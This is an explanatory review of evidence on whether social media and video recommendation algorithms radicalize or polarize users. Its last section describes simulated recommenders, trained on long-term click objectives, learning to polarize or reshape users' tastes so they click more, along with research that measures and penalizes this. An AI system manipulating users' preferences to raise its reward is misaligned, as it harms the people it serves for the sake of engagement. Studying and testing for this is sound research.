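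Twenty-three minutes of viewing is too short to reveal slow effects. A shift of 0.005 per session would be far too small for the experiments to detect, but if the shifts lasted and added up, 50 sessions would move a viewer by 0.25, a quarter of the scale. The shifts might instead fade within a day, and surveying people right after they watch can't show which happens.

The first three experiments also changed people's viewing less than the design suggests. Participants made at most four choices each, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is only a quarter to a half of one video. That is a small difference in viewing from which to expect a change of opinion. The recommendations weren't based on anyone's personal history. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism, where fears about YouTube are greatest.

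An experiment on the real site lasted longer. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, asked 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for a month. After a week of recording, the extension did one of three things for two weeks:

- For one group, it played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab, so that YouTube would take the user for someone who watched news.
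- For another, it displayed a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section.
- For the third, it changed nothing.

The banner had no observable effect. The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it. Their recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives, and this lasted after the hidden videos stopped. Users spent as much time on YouTube as before. Yu and colleagues estimated that recommendations influenced viewing more than viewing influenced later recommendations.

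This is good evidence that recommendations affect what people watch, whatever their prior tastes. But the extra news had no effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. The experiment pushed people towards balanced news, so it can't show what a month of extra extremist videos would do. Still, it makes it harder to assume that changing what people watch changes their beliefs.

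### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok learns from short clips, and its users choose even less of what they see. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Kaufman and colleagues ran 323 audits with automated accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favored one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024.

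By the definition above, Republican accounts on TikTok were in a tighter filter bubble than Democratic accounts. They received about 11.8% more videos that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, or about 112 for every 100 if that is a relative difference. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the opposing party than Republican accounts did.

The difference matters in an election, but it doesn't show radicalization, because feeds can favor one party without becoming more extreme. It also doesn't prove that TikTok intended to help the Republicans. A neutral system might find more matches for Republican accounts if, for instance, more pro-Republican videos were available. These averages also don't show how quickly TikTok personalizes a new user's feed, or what human viewers would have thought of the videos.

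### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement may be about different versions of YouTube. Tufekci wrote before the company began demoting borderline videos in 2019, while most of the audits and experiments came later. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos less often overall, though it did not cover personalized recommendations and warned that the problem remained. Nobody outside YouTube can rerun the old system to check what it did.

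But the 2019 changes can't fully explain why studies found so little radicalization. Hosseinmardi's browsing data began in 2016, and they also contained little sign that YouTube was making viewers more radical. Liu and colleagues partly got around the changes by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones.

A second reason is that bots click on things people ignore. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that suggests items liked by similar users. Following its recommendations blindly led to niche content, including extreme content. Simulated users with their own tastes rarely chose these items, and the system could then learn to recommend them less.

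The share of extreme videos among YouTube's suggestions can differ greatly from the share a person watches. Suppose 2 of 100 suggestions are for extreme videos. A bot that clicks at random opens one 2% of the time. A person who finds each of the other 98 videos ten times as appealing opens an extreme one about 0.2% of the time. An audit that counts suggestions would correctly measure what YouTube offered but overstate this person's extreme viewing by a factor of ten. Someone who finds the extreme videos ten times as appealing as the rest would open one about 17% of the time.

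Studies also differ in whether they look for the cause in viewers' demand or in the supply of videos. People with extreme views look for videos that suit them, while creators make more of whatever earns them views and money. Some demand may become visible only once there are videos to meet it. The recommender also affects supply by helping to determine which channels grow. Facebook's ranking had a similar effect on the Polish party that published more attacks after 2018.

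Most experiments vary the recommendations but leave the stock of videos the same, so they can't detect effects on what creators produce. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism as a process that depends on both what people watch and what platforms encourage creators to produce. It concludes that extremism is "not just algorithmically delivered" but also shaped by a lopsided information environment.

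### Does a small share of a vast audience matter?

Averages can hide a serious effect on a few people. YouTube has over 250 million active users in the US, so if its recommendations radicalized one in a thousand, that would be more than 250,000 people. A few of them could do great harm, and even those who stay peaceful may influence politics more than most people do, because strong partisans tend to be more politically active.

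None of the experiments could have detected an effect of this size. A study of 9,000 people would include about nine who were susceptible. If slanted recommendations moved each of them by half of Liu and colleagues' scale, the study's average would shift by 0.0005. The smallest shift those experiments could reliably detect was 0.02, 40 times as large. The researchers had trouble recruiting as many participants as they did, so a much bigger experiment of the same kind may not be feasible.

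But the argument shows only that such an effect is possible. The figure of one in a thousand is made up, and one could apply the same calculation to any harm too rare to measure, or to benefits. If recommendations draw even a few far-right viewers towards more moderate videos, as the bot experiment suggests they could, the same vast audience would multiply that effect too.

Viewing figures alone can't show whether recommendations lead people to extreme videos, because some viewers find those videos in other ways. Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew their histories from a pool of 4,583 more active viewers, of whom 90, or about 2%, had a history dominated by far-right news. To work out YouTube's share of the responsibility, researchers would need to know how many of those 90 would have found the same videos through a subscription, a search or a link from another site.

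## Does switching a feed algorithm on or off change political attitudes?

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for three months. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on polarization. In a 2023 experiment on X, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became slightly more conservative on current political issues, but people who switched the other way didn't change. The researchers attribute this to people following new accounts because of the algorithm and still following them after they turn it off. The evidence for an effect comes from about 1,200 X users.

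### Three months of altered feeds in 2020

Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The lead academics had the final say over the papers. In three experiments, the researchers altered the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers from September to December and compared these volunteers with others who kept the normal feed.

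| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order (Facebook and Instagram) | More political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Less political news | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources (Facebook) | Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | None detected |

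Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the first experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. It covered more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw less incivility and more untrustworthy content. These changes could cancel out, since the first might soften people's views of their opponents and the second might harden them.

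Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, also led the experiment that removed every reshared post. Facebook's staff had worried for years about misinformation among reshares, but removing them made no detectable difference to people's political opinions. Guess discusses all three experiments in the Niskanen Center interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, and Platformer describes this one in *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*.

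The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 Facebook users. For one group, the researchers moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning further down the feed. The average user in this group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources out of 255, compared with 143 out of 267 in the comparison group. Posts from sources with the opposite leaning rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of views, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. People with the altered feed also saw slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation.

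The researchers measured eight kinds of attitude after the election, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them. If a feeling-thermometer gap has an SD of 25 points, 0.12 SD is 3 points. They also tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as strong partisans, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

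The null result may partly be due to how little of the feed is political. For the median American user, 6.9% of views were of political posts, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. If the average participant's 267 daily posts had the same mix, about 10 were political posts from like-minded sources. Cutting like-minded posts by a third would remove three or four of these a day, while people were also hearing about the election on television and in conversation. Nyhan and colleagues also found that people reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

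Meta drew a broader conclusion. Nick Clegg, then one of its most senior executives, wrote that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Just Security's *The Meta Studies* called this argument misleading, and some of the researchers also objected. According to Fortune (2023), they told reporters that testing three changes over a few months couldn't show the long-term effects of algorithms people had been using for years.

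### Meta's emergency measures

Facebook changed its usual algorithm for part of those three months. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that these measures changed the feed that Guess and colleagues had used as their comparison.

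Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in Facebook's normal feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of links to more than a thousand news sites, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that the emergency measures might therefore explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

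A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, there were 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the measures cut the algorithmic feed's count by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have had about 78 without them (59/0.76). The algorithmic feed would still have had fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

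The real correction could be smaller, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated websites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with two or more misinformation reports. The measures were also in place for only part of the experiment. But the correction could be larger if a surge in election misinformation hid some of the measures' effect.

The public knows little about when the measures applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked memo that Jackson had helped write for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to how likely its software rated them to be hate speech or incitement, and it also demoted posts that contained keywords about voter fraud. It ended the keyword measure on 30 November and the other in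 early December, weeks before the experiment finished, then brought both back after the attack. The shift that Bagchi and colleagues measured lasted from 3 November to 8 March, which doesn't closely match the known dates of the measures.

The researchers stood by their methods and results, according to Jackson. They had already acknowledged in the paper that another ranking system might have produced different results, though they didn't mention the 63 measures. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing. *Science* published an editorial alongside the letter, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, told the Wall Street Journal that "no correction was warranted", but that he wanted readers to know about the concerns before another election (excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts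 on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

Bagchi and colleagues' letter is mainly about what people saw, and it has no new data on attitudes. But if the measures made Facebook's feed calmer than usual, the experiment could have missed an effect of switching from the ordinary feed to a chronological one. This is less of a problem for the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, because Facebook ranked the feeds of both groups, but their results also come from an unusual period.

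### Turning the algorithm on at X

All three Meta experiments started with people who already used an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, without X's cooperation. X let its users choose between "Following", which was chronological in 2023, and "For You", the algorithmic feed. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment.

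At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They then compared people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it, looking separately at switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feed had no effect.

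| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | p-value | Algorithm switched off | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.014 | −0.06 | 0.081 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.016 | +0.04 | 0.150 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.026 | 0.00 | 0.992 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.007 | +0.01 | 0.773 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | 0.004 | +0.02 | 0.453 |
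| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.824 | 0.00 | 0.883 |

An effect of 0.12 SD is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who switched the algorithm on was more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On single questions, 40.9% of those who switched had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. Similarly, 25.2% of those who switched believed the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

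Like Meta's result, X's showed no change in affective polarization in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to move in seven weeks. However, other researchers have shifted affective polarization in an experiment by re-ranking hostile posts on X.

### What the algorithm added and removed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers used Llama 3, a language model, to classify the posts by political leaning and type of account.

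| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From news organizations | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two feeds of the same people. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had roughly five times as many likes.

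Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed. More than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans. The biggest political change was that news organizations' share of posts fell by more than half, so it is hard to tell whether people's opinions moved because they saw a few more conservative posts, because activists replaced news organizations, or both.

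The researchers reported that switching the algorithm on also changed whom people followed. They collected follow lists from 2,387 consenting participants, 556 of whom had started with the chronological feed. Among those 556, 11.7% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The increase in follows of activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

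Following a new account changes the chronological feed too. Someone who follows an activist after seeing a funny post in "For You" will keep seeing the activist's posts when they go back to "Following". Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on with those of people who had never switched. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

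These results fit the explanation but don't prove that the new follows changed anyone's opinions. People might have become more conservative for another reason, such as posts they saw in "For You", and then followed conservative accounts. The researchers did not randomly assign follows, so they can't tell which came first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said he thought the effect arose because the algorithm amplified engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. He thought the same system might favor another side elsewhere.

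### How much weight can the X result bear?

The evidence that switching the algorithm on has a political effect comes from 1,206 people, split into groups of 580 and 626. They had chosen the chronological feed although it wasn't the default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure other possible differences, such as a desire for control.

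Several of the p-values are close to 0.02, which is modest evidence given how many outcomes the researchers tested. They combined the survey answers into seven measures and tested each in two directions, for 14 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one p-value below 0.05 would be more likely than not. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below about 0.0036. The index of all policy and news opinions, which the researchers built to deal with this problem, narrowly misses that threshold with a p-value of 0.004. But the correction is too strict here, because the outcomes overlap.

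The estimate may still be too high. Its margin of error implies that if the true effect were 0.06 SD, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect only about 29% of the time. Those significant estimates would average about 0.11 SD, because only overestimates would be large enough to reach significance. A single significant result near 0.12 SD is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

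The evidence that switching on and switching off have different effects looks stronger. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, it should have made people about 0.12 SD less conservative. The estimate was +0.02, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. This part of the experiment had 3,759 people, almost certainly enough to detect an effect as large as −0.12. Either the algorithm affects the two groups differently or its effects don't reverse within seven weeks.

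About 22% of the people who took the first survey did not complete the last one. The rate was nearly the same for both assigned feeds, and slightly higher for people who had to switch feeds. The researchers calculated how much these dropouts could have distorted the results and concluded that they could not explain the findings. Most participants reported their own compliance, but 89% of those whose feed setting the researchers could check had kept to their assigned feed.

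The effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this properly. The study also covers only one platform during one summer. Elon Musk, who has strong political views, had bought Twitter the previous October, though he did not publicly endorse Trump until July 2024. His ownership may not fully explain the effects, since Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content before he bought it.

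Four outside researchers who commented for Science Media Centre Spain generally praised the study's design but warned against applying the result to other platforms or countries. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, added that the study doesn't show how X's algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. A replication that recruited a few thousand users of the chronological feed would help establish the size of the effect, but only if X's current algorithm were similar enough to the one from 2023.

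### Why switching off can miss an earlier effect

An algorithm's effect on someone's opinions can have two parts:

total effect = lasting part + passing part

Some effects of a feed algorithm last after a person stops using it, including opinions they have already formed and accounts they continue to follow. Other effects are temporary and depend on what the algorithm is showing them now.

Suppose the algorithm has moved a user's opinions by 0.12 SD, of which 0.10 is lasting and 0.02 would fade once the algorithm is switched off. If researchers switch it off and compare the user with someone who still has it, they will find a difference of 0.02 SD. That is about the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could detect with more than 23,000 people, so the experiment would probably produce a null result even though most of the original effect remains.

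But if the algorithm never had any effect, switching it off would also produce a null result. The Meta experiments are therefore good evidence that turning off the algorithm for three months does little to reduce polarization, but much weaker evidence about whether the algorithm contributed to it. Nyhan and colleagues similarly wrote that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use and that experiments with new users are needed. They also warned that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good.

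Gauthier and colleagues argue that Meta's null results can be partly explained by people continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm. This explanation may not carry over easily from X to Facebook, for two reasons. X's algorithmic feed introduces people to new accounts by showing many posts from accounts they don't follow, while Facebook's feed in 2020 mostly drew on friends, pages and groups they had already chosen. (Facebook has since become more like X in this respect.) Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of their experiment depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. This counts a little against the idea that the algorithm's influence builds up over time, but few of their participants can have been new to the site.

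### A design that could separate the two parts

Researchers would need to start with people who have never used the algorithm, ideally new users on the day they open an account. They could assign each person at random to one of four groups and survey them after each year:

| Group | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chronological | Chronological |
| B | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |
| C | Algorithmic | Chronological |
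| D | Chronological | Algorithmic |

At the end, the difference between B and A would give the total effect of using the algorithm for two years. The difference between C and A would show what remained a year after people stopped using it. Comparing B with C would repeat the Meta experiments, and comparing D with A would repeat the part of the X experiment that found an effect.

To test the explanation about follows, the researchers could randomly pick half of group C and, with their consent, reset the accounts they follow to a list from before they used the algorithm. The researchers would need to collect this list beforehand, for example by asking new users to choose some accounts before seeing any recommendations. If that half's opinions moved back towards group A's while the other half's didn't, the follows would be responsible.

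To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two groups, an experiment needs about 6,300 people per group, or roughly 25,000 across all four. The Facebook experiments had close to that number. Controlling new accounts for two years is a bigger obstacle than the number of people, and would be very difficult without a platform's cooperation.

Even this design would miss effects on society as a whole, including how politicians and publishers adapt to the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials work well for outcomes that depend on individuals alone but poorly for societal polarization, where people influence one another. People assigned to the normal feed may also talk to people assigned to the new one, which makes the two groups more alike.

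A platform could avoid some of these problems by changing the feed for whole regions at different times. Authors in those regions would then have a reason to adapt. But researchers would have only a few dozen regions to compare instead of thousands of people, so they could detect only large effects.

### Paying people to leave

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay a randomly chosen group to stop using a platform for several weeks. These studies are sometimes cited alongside the feed experiments, but they measure the effect of quitting the platform temporarily, not the effect of changing its feed algorithm.

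| | Changing the ranking | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The choice and order of posts | All use of the platform |
| What remains | Friends, followed accounts and most of the habit | Only what people do elsewhere |
| What it measures | The effect of one ranking compared with another | The effect of the platform compared with whatever replaces it |

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also their relatives' opinions, local groups and links to news. They may spend the time watching cable television or seeing friends, which have their own effects. If deactivation reduces polarization, the cause could be the ranking, the people on the platform or less exposure to politics, so a chronological feed might not have the same benefit.

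The two methods overlap somewhat. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed also made people spend less time on Facebook and Instagram, so their experiment was partly a mild form of deactivation. Deactivation studies include only people willing to leave for the payment offered, and heavy users may want more than researchers can afford.

Gauthier and colleagues cite two deactivation experiments. In the first, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. The second was part of the Meta collaboration, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists it as a 2024 paper on Facebook and Instagram. In that study, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump in people's reported votes, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

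Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivating an account can have political effects even when switching off the algorithm has none, because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. That fits their theory, but deactivation is also a far bigger change, so it could have larger effects even if follows didn't matter. Researchers could test this by paying a third group to stay on the platform and unfollow every political account.

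## Can a ranking system change the tastes it is trained to predict?

In computer simulations, recommenders that maximize clicks over many steps have learned to shift users' tastes so that those users click more later. Nobody has shown that a recommender on a real platform has learned to do this, although YouTube and Meta have worked with training methods that could make it possible. Rankings can also move towards more extreme content even when the system doesn't optimize for future clicks and users' tastes stay the same, because popular posts get high positions and high positions make posts more popular.

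### Russell's claim and what it needs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of the claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the solution for an algorithm that maximizes clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to find items the user already likes. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter had already argued in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) that a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm could learn to manipulate a social network's users.

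A recommender system gets more clicks from predictable users, even if they are no more inclined to click. Suppose someone wants either politics or sport on any given day, with equal probability, and clicks on 60% of the items that match what they want that day and none of the others. A system that can't tell which they want will average 0.30 clicks per item. If the person comes to want politics every day, it will average 0.60 by showing only politics.

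Russell's claim needs three things to be true:

- The system's objective covers many steps. If only the next click counts, a change that pays off later brings no gain.
- Recommendations alter tastes, and the altered tastes lead to more clicks.
- The system has data from which to learn this, such as records of users who saw the same kind of item many times.

The experiments on YouTube and X give the second condition some support, since changing the recommendations had some lasting effect on what people watched or whom they followed, but little or none on their opinions.

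A feed full of extreme posts would not confirm the claim, because such posts may attract more immediate clicks. If so, a system trained only to maximize the next click would show them too.

### A 20-step example

Suppose a system makes 20 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a calm item and a provocative one. The user clicks on a calm item with probability 0.30. The probability for a provocative item starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.05 each time the user sees one, up to 0.60.

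A ranker that maximizes the next click shows a calm item, because the user has a 0.30 chance of clicking it and a 0.20 chance of clicking a provocative one. The user's tastes don't change, so the ranker makes the same choice at every step. A planner that maximizes total clicks shows provocative items from the start.

| Expected clicks after | Calm items only | Provocative items only |
|---|---|---|
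| 1 step | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 steps | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 steps | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| 20 steps | 6.00 | 10.20 |

The planner gets fewer clicks at first, catches up after five steps and ends up with 70% more. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor at each step. Even if each click counts for only 70% as much as one a step earlier, provocative items come out ahead, but at 65% calm items do.

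The next-click ranker can reach the same result by chance, without optimizing for later clicks. Many systems show a few items at random to gather data. If this user happens to get three provocative items that way, the probability of a click on the next one is 0.35, and the ranker will show provocative items from then on.

### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a system on many steps at once. The system tries actions and learns which sequences bring the largest total reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues named YouTube and Meta among the leaders in applying reinforcement learning to recommenders, and wrote that it had significantly improved real-world performance. Facebook has also tried using it to adjust notifications. The ranking function that YouTube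 described in 2024 accounts for how satisfied a user will be after the next click, so it meets Russell's first condition, though its target is satisfaction rather than clicks.

Other published systems have similar aims. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* describes FeedRec, a 2019 system that its developers tested on synthetic and shopping data. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) is about getting people to return. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a method that adds up rewards only within a single visit, so a change of taste has less time to increase the reward.

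Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that platforms became interested in long-term objectives partly to reduce clickbait. A long-term objective accounts for the later clicks lost to a misleading thumbnail, but it also rewards influence that builds up over many recommendations, which is harder to detect.

The third condition, suitable data, is harder to meet because these systems learn largely from records of what an earlier recommender showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with ten items, whose rewards rise from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old recommender shows the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best only once. A system that learns directly from these records settles on the middle items, because the reward multiplied by the number of showings is 30 for items 5 and 6 but only 10 for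 item 10.

The remedy, called off-policy correction, gives more weight to records of items that the new system would show more often than the old one did. With this correction, the system finds item 10. The correction could also help a system learn that provocative items increase engagement after several showings, but only if the records include some users who saw several in a row.

### What simulated recommenders have learned

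*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test of Russell's idea. It traces the causal path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to later clicks and reward. If influencing opinions this way raises the expected reward, a system can learn to do it, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

By their definition, a recommender actually exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect tastes. The planner in the 20-step example meets this definition because, with fixed tastes, it would show calm items, which would get 6 clicks instead of 4. A system that shows extreme posts only because they get immediate clicks does not meet it. Researchers can switch off the effect on tastes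 in a simulation, but not on a real platform.

Their own simulation makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user sees something from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts goes up, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five such users with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action. With left-wing users, it learned to do this:

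1. In roughly the first quarter, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist, whose tastes it could not shift, it just recommended what the user already liked. It also used the three phases on partisan users it had not met in training. (Language models trained on user feedback have shown a similar ability to pick out susceptible people, which a later section covers.)

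A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks as Kasirzadeh and Evans's system. It chose posts at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their system kept learning to polarize users when a safer strategy would have done nearly as well. But the result also suggests that tampering with users' tastes may add few clicks. The comparison is hard to interpret, since about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and would have polarized users too.

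The result depends on the assumption that opposing posts polarize people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that assumption on social media research, but Meta's 2020 experiment, which showed Facebook users more posts from opposing sources, found no such effect.

### Measuring and penalizing a shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted companies to be able to check whether a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. Their method trains a model on past records to predict what users will choose. The model infers tastes from those choices and simulates how the tastes would change under a new recommender.

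To judge whether a change in users' tastes is suspicious, they compare the new tastes with "safe" ones. These can be the tastes users started with, or the tastes users would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

The test used 1,000 simulated users. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, measured first by their tastes at the time and then by the two sets of safe tastes.

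| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next item only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the one that considered only the next item, but users ended up choosing items that scored slightly below zero by their original tastes. The next-item recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but by less. Training the long-term recommender to score well on all three measures largely removed the problem. The researchers describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

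A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers repeated the test with estimates from their model. The estimates ranked the penalized and unpenalized long-term recommenders in the right order but overstated how well the unpenalized one did. In one case, its estimated total over the three measures was 7.17, while the actual total was 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. Their simulated users chose less randomly when their tastes reached certain points, so the recommender gained more by moving users' tastes to those points. Real users may have no such points, or their tastes may be much harder to change.

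A simpler fix is to reward the system for the clicks a user would have made with their original opinions, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests. In the 20-step example, provocative items would then count for 4 clicks, fewer than calm ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

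### Choosing models by retention can stand in for planning

A company can get some of the effects of planning from rankers that score items only by the chance of the next click. Suppose it tests two of them on the user in the 20-step example. Version A estimates click probabilities correctly and shows calm items. Version B mistakenly overestimates the click probability of provocative items by 0.15, so it shows those instead. A gets more clicks in a test of fewer than five steps. In a 20-step test, B gets 10.2 clicks to A's 6, so the company releases B, which behaves like a ranker that plans ahead although neither version does.

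*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a simple game to show that the choice of training method can lead a learner to sacrifice current reward for future reward. In each round, a learner can give up 0.5 points to add 1 point to its reward in the next round. The researchers trained learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so the learners should never make this trade, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to make the trade, because those that happened to make it had higher scores when the selection took place and so survived.

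Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy model of a news site, where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its subject and users who disliked their recommendations visited less. They selected the recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed more and some types of user left sooner. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type remained. A recommender can therefore make its audience more predictable by losing the unpredictable members, and this may look the same as a change of taste in averages for the whole platform.

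The researchers also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

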